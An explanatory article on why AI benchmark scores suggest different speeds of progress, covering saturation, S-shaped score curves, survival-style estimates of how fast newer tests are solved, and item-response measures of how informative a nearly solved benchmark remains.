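# AI progress on the hardest benchmarks compared with older ones

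## Why does progress look fast on some benchmarks and slow on others?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks resemble school exams. MMLU, one of the older ones, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. In others, models do a piece of work, such as repairing a program or finding a proof. Much of what people believe about the speed of AI progress comes from tracking these scores over time, but different benchmarks give very different impressions of that speed, even when the same models take them.

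The same new model can look like a small improvement on older benchmarks and a large one on a newer benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares a model the company released in September 2026 with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles, the new model scored 98.5% and the earlier one 97.5%. On GPQA Diamond the scores were 96.0% and 94.6%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a much newer test, they were 64.6% and 22.4%.

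### Where a score comes from

A tester gives the model each task and grades the output using an answer key, an automatic check, or a human or AI judge. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, testers instead divide the number of actions a human needed on each level by the number the model needed, then square the result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model taking 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore earns 1% rather than 10%.

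A model's score can also depend heavily on test conditions that headlines tend to leave out. Testers have to choose a harness, for example, which is the software that passes tasks to the model and manages its notes and tools. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% under the standard harness used for every company's models and 99.9% under one that preserves its hidden reasoning from step to step. OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% next to a 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about the changed settings. Even within the standard harness, lowering GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from maximum to low cut its score from 62.7% to 17.5%.

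Charts of AI progress normally follow frontier models, which are among the most capable when released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, studied whether AI capabilities have accelerated, and by default it counted only models that scored higher than every earlier model. The line on such a chart connects successive record holders, often from different companies.

### Why benchmarks wear out

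When the best models score near a benchmark's practical maximum, they have little left to gain and the benchmark no longer separates them. This is called saturation. The practical maximum is often a little below 100% because some official answers are wrong. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. They distinguish it from stagnation, where the top models are level with one another but still well short of the maximum. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when someone builds a better kind of model. They acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

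Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the field then moves on to others. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, but adds that a company may have other reasons, such as cost, for leaving a number out. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index and replaces them as they saturate. When it replaced three older tests with new ones in January 2026, the top score on the index was 50, compared with 73 on the previous version, although no model had become worse, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. Within the same year, the original version of one of the replacements, the physics test CritPt, was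 itself listed among the "legacy" tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, alongside GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

The best models score low again on each replacement benchmark. GDPx, a test of work in fields such as chip design and finance, appeared in November 2026 with a best score of 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). After GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI assembled a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026 (Greg Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*).

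A test reveals little about the differences between models when they all score near the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect, or when they all score near zero or the level of guessing, which is called a floor effect. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the level of guessing is 25%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each effect. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was far more capable. Two of its much later models, o1 and o3, would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. In a shorter account of the work, Ho and colleagues write that a benchmark allows comparisons only between models "in the middle".

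Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero unusually fast. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, four frontier models scored between 0.00% and 0.37%, differences too small to rank them reliably. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On ARC-AGI-1, the same model only equalled the previous best of 97.5%.

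### The S-shaped curve

Ho and colleagues describe the path from floor to ceiling with a simple formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, on a scale whose zero and unit are set by convention, and e is a constant, about 2.718. D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model should score 50%. The benchmark's discrimination, or slope, is a, which sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The score is close to 0% when C is far below D and close to 100% when C is far above D, so plotting score against capability gives an S-shaped curve.

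The S shape makes sense if a benchmark is a set of tasks of unequal difficulty. A weak model can do almost none of them. Once models are capable enough to do tasks of typical difficulty, each small improvement lets them do many more, until only a few of the hardest remain. The more the tasks vary in difficulty, the longer and more gradual the rise in scores. Ho and colleagues chose the curve largely for its simplicity, and estimate C, D and a from the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Real scores do tend to follow a rough S over time or as developers use more computing power.

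Suppose capability starts at 0 and rises by 1 unit a year, and the best model of each year takes three tests. The tests have difficulties of 0, 3 and 6, and each has a discrimination of 1. The table gives the scores in percent, with the gain over the previous year in brackets (calculated before rounding).

| Year | Capability | Easy test (D = 0) | Middle test (D = 3) | Hard test (D = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
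| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1 (+23.1) | 11.9 (+7.2) | 0.7 (+0.4) |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1 (+15.0) | 26.9 (+15.0) | 1.8 (+1.1) |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3 (+7.2) | 50.0 (+23.1) | 4.7 (+2.9) |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2 (+2.9) | 73.1 (+23.1) | 11.9 (+7.2) |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3 (+1.1) | 88.1 (+15.0) | 26.9 (+15.0) |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8 (+0.4) | 95.3 (+7.2) | 50.0 (+23.1) |

Between years 3 and 4, the score rises by 2.9 points on the easy test, 23.1 on the middle one and 7.2 on the hard one, although the underlying improvement in capability is the same. Capability improves at a steady rate over the whole period, but someone who watched only the easy test would see progress slow almost to a stop. Someone who watched only the hard test would see the gains grow every year, with the score at first almost tripling annually, and might well conclude that progress was explosive. On the middle test, progress seems to speed up and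 then slow down.

Scores rise fastest on the test whose difficulty is closest to the current frontier, which may not be the hardest test available. An analyst who follows the easy test up to year 3 and then switches to the middle one will therefore record a gain of 7.2 points in the last year on the easy test and 23.1 points in the first year on the middle one. Progress appears to have tripled in speed, but all of the increase comes from switching tests.

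A test's discrimination, or slope, also affects how fast its score rises. If the middle test had a slope of 2 instead of 1, its score would rise from 50% to 88.1% between years 3 and 4, and the test would be nearly saturated a year later. For this reason, Ho and colleagues warn that a run of benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead. The benchmarks' slopes and the gaps in difficulty between them can't be determined from their raw scores, and a cluster of steep tests at similar levels would all saturate at about the same time even if progress were steady.

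The formula explains much of OpenAI's table. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA Diamond were already on the flat upper part of the curve, where even a large improvement can add only a point or two. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the two models are only 4 points apart, at 166 and 162, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from dozens of benchmarks.

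The curve doesn't explain every difference. On LifeSciBench, a life-science test, the older model scored 59.9% and the newer one 60.3%, although improvement should be most visible in that range. The test may have a gentle slope or a practical maximum well below 100%. A simpler explanation would be that the new model isn't much better at life science. The formula treats capability as one number, but real models improve unevenly. When Lee breaks the index down by field, GPT-6 Astra sets a record in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Some of the contrast between benchmarks therefore reflects real differences in progress, but raw scores alone don't show how much.

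### Better, how much better, and whether faster

People use benchmark scores to answer three separate questions: which of two models is better, how much better it is, and whether improvement is speeding up. In the worked example, the year-4 model is clearly better than the year-3 model because it scores higher on every test. How much better is harder to say, because the gap ranges from 2.9 to 23.1 points depending on the test. Judging whether improvement is speeding up requires comparing gains, which is only possible on an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal differences in the thing measured.

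Temperature in degrees Celsius has this property, but test scores generally don't, as Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Lewis's point also applies to tests without floors or ceilings. Their scores could stretch some ranges of ability and squeeze others while still putting models in roughly the right order.

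Apparent jumps in progress are hard to confirm when a model solves some of the hardest tasks in a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the leading model two months before. But the new model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its ability, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee observed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the model was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody could say by how much, or whether the apparent acceleration was more than a statistical artefact.

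Researchers have responded in different ways. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) favors harder tests, because a useful benchmark has to find where models still struggle. Ho and colleagues, most of them also at Epoch AI, would put all the tests on one scale, so that easy and hard ones each count where they are informative. METR prefers a natural unit, time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) welcomed this as a way to draw one trend line through models that no single benchmark could cover. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Lewis would not draw conclusions about rates of progress from any of these numbers. A single scale would recover the steady progress in the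 worked example, but only because all three tests there follow the same curve, and Lewis sees no good reason to assume that real benchmarks do.

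## How fast have scores risen on successive generations of benchmarks?

Tests of academic knowledge, mathematics, abstract puzzles and software engineering have all gone through several generations. The table lists each test's release month, a leading model's score at the time, the months in which a model first passed 50% and 90%, and the best recent score. All scores are percentages. "By" before a month means that a model was certainly above the threshold that month, though another may have passed it earlier.

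| Field | Benchmark | Released | Score at release | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | Sep 2020 | 44 | by Dec 2021 | Dec 2023 | — |
| Knowledge | GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39 | Mar 2024 | Nov 2025 | 96.0 |
| Knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 8.3 | Feb 2026 | not yet | 74.2 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Oct 2021 | 55 | at release | Mar 2023 | — |
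| Mathematics | MATH | Mar 2021 | 7 | Jun 2022 | 2024 | — |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | under 2 | early 2026 | not by Jun 2026 | 87 (Jun 2026) |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | about 5 | by Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 97.6 |
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | near 0 | by Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | 98.5 |
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | under 5 | Dec 2025 | by Jul 2026 | 95.0 |
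| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | 0.4 | Sep 2026 | not yet | 79 |
| Software | HumanEval | Jul 2021 | 29 | by Mar 2023 | May 2024 | — |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33 | late 2024 | Apr 2026 | 95.5 (Jun 2026) |
| Software | SWE-bench Pro | Sep 2025 | 23 | by Dec 2025 | not by Jun 2026 | 80.3 (Jun 2026) |

Some entries depend on test conditions. The 50% date and best score for Humanity's Last Exam are for models using tools, and the ARC-AGI-3 entries are for ARC Prize's standard harness. The Tier 4 figures from June 2026 on are for a corrected edition of the test. A dash marks an old test that both OpenAI and Anthropic left out of the main score tables for their autumn 2026 models.

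### Knowledge

Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90% on MMLU in December 2023, a little over three years after the benchmark's release. Models reached 90% on GPQA Diamond two years after its release, although its questions are much harder.

A test's practical maximum is hard to estimate from such a short history of scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to the end of 2025 and fitted growth curves to the record scores on five benchmarks, with only seven to ten record scores for each. The curves levelled off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond estimate was too low, as GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% nine months after the data end. For HumanEval, the best-fitting curve levelled off at an impossible 104%, and for GSM8K and MATH, a straight line fitted better than any S-shaped curve.

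Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from specialists in hundreds of disciplines. When it was released, GPT-4o answered about 3% correctly and o1, an early reasoning model, answered 8.3%. Reasoning models are trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the exam's creators thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025.

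They were slightly too optimistic, by an amount that depends on which scores count. Live Science gave the record as 48.4% on February 12, 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, scored 53.1% with tools, according to the leaderboard in LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% without tools in April, according to figures R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents.

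Progress on HLE has been uneven. xAI reported 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* from There's AI For That. The score rose only about 30 points over the next 16 months, and for part of 2026 it hardly moved. With tools, Mythos Preview scored 64.7% in April, Mythos 5 scored 64.5% in June, and Fable 5.1 scored about 65% in September. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the exam had stagnated but was not saturated. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* then reported 74.2%. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields, so scores can probably still rise.

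The best score on HLE can also depend heavily on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Fable 5 55.5% in the firm's own runs, while OpenAI lists the same model at 63.8% with tools. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model on very hard mathematics, scored 57.2% on HLE with tools, behind Claude models that it beat easily on FrontierMath.

### Mathematics

The shift from one test to the next is easiest to see in mathematics, because Epoch AI publishes scores for many of the same models on tests of different difficulty. GSM8K consists of school word problems. OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong American high-school students. FrontierMath has original problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days.

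In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K and 1% of the mock competition. Scores on the competition then rose to 6% with GPT-4o in May 2024, 31% with o1-preview that September, 73% with o1 in December, and 91% with GPT-5 in August 2025. After years of almost no visible progress, scores on this test went from about 10% to 90% in roughly a year. On FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, GPT-4o solved none of the problems and GPT-5 solved 27%.

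Longer reasoning accounts for a good part of the rise in scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22% of the competition problems when it answered directly and 58% when it could first reason for up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That 36-point gain is larger than many gains between model generations.

No model reached 2% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 when the benchmark launched in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI's o3-mini passed 10% within three months. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

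Tier 4, a smaller set of still harder problems, came out eight months after the other tiers, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records 13% for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, or six problems out of 48. Gemini 3 Pro later got 19% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Fable 5 scored 88% on the new Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Digital Applied reports that the corrections raised scores across the board. The rise from 38% to 88% therefore reflects both better models and a better test, and it is unclear in which month a model would have passed 50% on a sound version.

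The last gain, from Fable 5's 88% in June to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% in September, amounts to four problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revised tier has 43 problems, two of them public. On the 41 private ones, 88% means 36 solved and 97.6% means 40.

The best models score low again on its successor, FrontierMath Erdős. To solve a problem, a model has to prove or disprove an open conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

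### Puzzles and software

Models took five years to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-1, longer than on any other test in the table. Scores rose little as language models grew larger during those years, then rose sharply with reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 scored well above 50% in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% a year later.

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 almost exactly a year later. Models took nine months to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-2 and six months on ARC-AGI-3. Early ARC-AGI-3 scores were below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores rose to 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September, and Fable 5.2 then scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Under the harness that preserves a model's hidden reasoning, GPT-6 Astra overtakes Fable 5.2, scoring 99.9%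 to Fable's 97.7%, so whether models have passed 90% on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness used.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The speed of this progress surprised ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark and had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

Software tests have moved from short functions (HumanEval) to repairs in real open-source programs (SWE-bench Verified) and then to harder repairs (SWE-bench Pro). R&D World's table lists Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 and 80.3% on Pro. MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and METR, is meant to find the outer limits of AI coding, and models may work for weeks to rebuild entire programs from scratch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model had already reached 56% about two weeks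 after the benchmark's launch.

New versions of software benchmarks now come out so often that few long series of scores exist. The top score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 88.0% in June 2026. By September, developers were reporting scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where GPT-6 Astra led with 57.9%. The same model scored 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1 and 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0. Combining scores from different versions into one series would wrongly suggest that the model was getting worse.

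### Are newer tests solved faster?

By a simple count, scores have risen faster on newer benchmarks. For the six tests in the table released before 2024, scores took a median of about three years from release to reach 90%, ranging from 17 months for GSM8K to just over six years for ARC-AGI-1. Scores have reached 90% on three of the later tests, after 14, 16 and 20 months.

The next table shows three measures of speed, calculated from the dates and scores above. Points per year covers the period from release to the 90% mark, or to the latest score if no model had reached 90%. "Over" means the climb wasn't finished at the last available score.

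| Benchmark | Points per year | Months from 10% to 90% | Months from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14 | started higher | 24 or more |
| GPQA Diamond | 26 | started higher | 20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36 | over 21 | over 9 |
| GSM8K | 26 | started higher | started higher |
| MATH | about 25 | about 25 | about 25 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 54 | over 16 | over 3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 79 | 11 | 3 to 6 |
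| ARC-AGI-1 | 15 | over 60 | about 12 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 65 | 12 | about 7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 118 | over 4 | over 2 |
| HumanEval | 22 | started higher | 14 or more |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37 | started higher | about 17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 76 | started higher | over 6 |

Points per year is the least useful of these measures. ARC-AGI-3's figure is 118 on a 100-point test, because it scales eight months of very fast gains up to a full year, and gains can't continue at that rate for twelve months. The measure also counts a point gained near zero or near 100 the same as one gained in the middle of the range.

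Counting the months scores take to rise from 10% to 90% avoids that absurdity, but scores have covered that whole range on only four tests under the conditions the table uses. The rise took over five years on ARC-AGI-1, about two on MATH, and about one each on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4. These times suggest that progress has sped up, but they come from only four tests in two fields, and one test's answer key changed while scores were rising.

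### Tests without an end date

Comparing only the tests that models have solved makes it seem that they solve recent tests faster than they do. Models have had five years to reach 90% on a test from 2021, so the comparison includes both quick and slow cases from that time, but it includes a test from 2025 only if models solved it quickly. An average over solved tests leaves out HLE, which will have a long solution time once models solve it.

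Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only a minimum survival time for those patients. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts every case for as long as it was observed. Seven tests in the first table have come out since August 2024. Three reached 90%, after 14, 16 and 20 months. The other four had not reached 90% when last scored: ARC-AGI-3 after 8 months, SWE-bench Pro after 9, FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 after 19 and HLE after 22.

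The median solution time is 20 months, the point where the estimated share of unsolved tests drops below half. At 14 months, five tests are under observation and one reaches 90%, so the estimated share unsolved falls to 4/5, or 80%. At 16 months, one of the remaining four reaches 90%, and the share falls to 80% × 3/4 = 60%. The record for Tiers 1–3 stops at 19 months, so only two tests are left at 20 months. One of them reaches 90%, and the share falls to 30%. Leaving out the tests that had not reached 90% would have given a median of 16 months.

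The correction makes the newer tests look slower, but still much faster than the older group, whose median is three years. The estimate is fragile because it covers only seven tests. The median could fall again if SWE-bench Pro or the first three FrontierMath tiers have passed 90% since their last score here.

No formula can correct for tests missing from the table. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6 Astra scores 8.6% on the Legal Agent Benchmark and Fable 5.2 scores 7.2%. Adding that benchmark and FrontierMath Erdős would lengthen the list of unfinished cases. The older group has a selection problem too, since people mostly remember the old benchmarks that models went on to solve. A fair comparison would include an obscure test from 2020 that everyone abandoned when scores were at 30%, but such a test is unlikely to be in the table.

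### Different starting scores

How long models take to reach a given score after a benchmark's release also depends on where the first models started. They scored 55% on GSM8K and 33% on SWE-bench Verified, but near zero on FrontierMath and the ARC tests. Guessing adds to the difference, because MMLU and GPQA Diamond offer four options per question, while guessing on FrontierMath earns almost nothing. A score of 50% on MMLU or GPQA Diamond is therefore only a third of the way from the 25% expected from guessing to a perfect score.

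The people who build a test largely determine how high its first scores are. HLE's creators dropped questions that the models of the time could answer, which guaranteed a low first score. If they had started a year later with the same method, they would have had to find harder questions, and the exam might have remained useful for longer.

The time scores take to rise from 50% to 90% is a fairer basis for comparison, since it leaves out both the starting score and the period before models could do anything useful on the test. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took over six years from its release to reach 90%, but only about one year of that was the rise from 50%. The total was so long mostly because reasoning models were not yet available.

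How quickly scores rise from 50% to 80% seems to be related more to when the rise happened than to the age of the test. The rise took around two years on MMLU and MATH, ending in 2023 and 2024 respectively. It took about half as long on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of these tests, where it happened during 2025. It took about seven months on ARC-AGI-2 and at most six on FrontierMath Tier 4, ending in 2026 on both. SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern less well, since its rise took about 17 months and ended in April 2026, and HLE scores have been above 50% for nine months without reaching 80%.

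### Faster progress or steeper tests?

The best models do now cross the upper half of many hard tests in well under a year, where they once needed about two. But a test's slope affects the crossing time as much as the pace of capability does. In the S-shaped curve from the previous section, a score of 10% requires a capability of about 2.2/a below the test's difficulty, and 90% requires about 2.2/a above it, where a is the slope. The distance between the two is 4.4/a. If capability grows by r units a year, then

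years from 10% to 90% = 4.4 / (a × r)

The same rise in scores took about 25 months on MATH and 11 months on FrontierMath Tier 4, so scores rose about 2.3 times as fast on Tier 4. The dates alone don't show whether capability grew 2.3 times as fast, or grew at the same rate while Tier 4 scores were 2.3 times as sensitive to it.

The two tests quite plausibly differ in slope, because a test is steeper when its problems vary less in difficulty. MATH ranges from fairly easy school problems to demanding competition questions, while Tier 4 has a few dozen problems, all chosen for being exceptionally hard. Once a model could solve some of the Tier 4 problems, many of the others may not have been much harder. But research problems in different branches of mathematics could vary in difficulty more than school problems do. Tier 4 would then be less steep than MATH, and the real acceleration would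 be larger than 2.3.

Separating the two factors requires models that score somewhere between floor and ceiling on both tests, and there are often few of them. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock competition, so those scores are very little help in judging how far apart the two tests are in difficulty. GPT-5's scores of 91% on the competition and 27% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 are somewhat more useful, because at least the FrontierMath score is well away from both floor and ceiling.

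## What can a nearly solved benchmark still show?

The order of the best models on GPQA Diamond now depends largely on luck. *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from the testing firm Vals AI, ranked 138 models on the benchmark's 198 questions as of September 1, 2026. The top five scored between 93.94% and 95.45%, a gap of three questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February, was still first, and the much newer Claude Fable 5.1 was ninth. Vals AI considers the test saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

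The 198 questions are a sample of those that experts could have written, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, which is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n questions. It is about 1.5 points for a score of 95%, and about 2.2 points for the difference between two such scores. Statisticians normally want a gap of about twice the standard error before they treat it as real. By that standard, the leader can't be separated from any of the next 23 models, the lowest of which scored 90.9%. This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty because it treats the models' errors as unrelated. The models probably missed many of the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would separate more of them.

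Models kept improving after these scores leveled off. Epoch AI's capability index rose from 156 for GPT-5.3 Codex in February to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates barely overlap. Yet Fable 5 scored 93.18% in Vals AI's run, below the February leader.

### Where the information goes

A question that every model gets right can't help to rank them. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, has a measure of how much a question helps, called Fisher information. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to AI models, it is

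information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is the question's slope. The information from all the questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains. With a slope of 1, a question contributes 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, 0.0475 at 95%, and 0.0099 at 99%. One question at 50% therefore provides about as much information as five at 95% or 25 at 99%.

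Models are harder to tell apart near the top of a benchmark because the gaps between their scores shrink faster than the standard error. On 198 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points for a score of 50% and 1.5 points for a score of 95%. If all the questions are equally difficult, a small difference in capability produces a gap proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the score, while the standard error is proportional to the square root of P(1 − P). The ratio of gap to error is therefore less than half as large at 95% as at 50%, and the test would need about five times as many questions to make up for it.

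Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so the last useful ones are usually the hardest. In the simple model Esposito and Zhang (2026) present in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a question separates AI systems best when its difficulty matches the ability of frontier models, and less well if developers have been able to train for it. They also assume that replacement questions get steeply more expensive to write, because few experts can write questions at that level.

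Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, used 12 models' answers to 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks to estimate how many questions are still informative. At the middle of the models' ability range, 44% of the questions carried almost no information, compared with 88% at the level of the strongest model. These figures treat each question's estimated difficulty as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties lowers the 88% to 6.5%. The true share is evidently hard to estimate with so few models, several of which date from 2023.

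The same analysis could confidently rank only 2 of the 66 pairs of models. This is surprising because sampling error in a plain score on a test this large would be less than half a point. The result probably reflects uncertainty in the models' fitted abilities more than a shortage of informative questions.

The difficulty of very easy or very hard questions is also hard to estimate. If every model answers a question correctly, the data show only that even the weakest model can answer it, and its estimated difficulty drifts towards minus infinity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes this problem in a collection of 5,255 safety-test questions, many of which revealed little about a given model.

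### How common is saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out. They reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, selected the benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them, and added others to cover neglected types of test. The final set had 60 text-only benchmarks, ranging in age from one month to over nine years.

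To measure saturation, as distinct from stagnation well below the maximum, they built an index from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

S = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. The index S equals 1 if all five models tie and falls towards 0 as R grows. The value m is used in place of the number of questions, but is only the square root of the actual count. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

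Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (15 and 14 respectively). The share in these two categories was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. The difference is modest for such a gap in age, and the trend was not statistically significant. Still, when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent relationship with saturation.

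Part of the relationship with test size follows from the formula for S. If the best and fifth-best models score 94% and 91%, S is 0.91 on a test with 198 questions and 0.52 on one with 10,000, because the same gap is less likely to be noise on the larger test. This is an advantage of large tests, but it doesn't mean models take longer to solve them.

Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Popularity, measured by citations, had no significant effect after controlling for age.

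Many benchmark makers keep their questions private so that developers can't train on them. The best-known negative result on this practice, from Akhtar and colleagues, can't rule out a substantial benefit, because only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and concluded that hiding the questions doesn't protect a benchmark. But even finding none of the four saturated would have been weak evidence for secrecy, since there would be a 7% chance of that if private tests saturated as often as the whole sample.

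Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI was one example, but its first version has since saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* shows ten models from three companies at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026. Nobody could have predicted from these scores that the models would differ on ARC-AGI-3. Seven of the ten have a score on it: six are above 96%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is at 35%. Differences in the harness may explain some of that gap, since the scores for GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 match those obtained with hidden reasoning preserved.

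### What the index measures

The table shows how much the index depends on the square root. The first two rows use invented scores for a test with 198 questions. The other rows use published scores, and the last column recalculates S with the actual number of questions.

| Test | Best and fifth-best score (%) | Questions | S with the square root | S with the real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, high scores | 94 and 91 | 198 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
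| Invented, low scores | 3 and 1 | 198 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | 95.45 and 93.94 | 198 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| MATH-500 | 99.2 and 98.2 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | about 79 and 78 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

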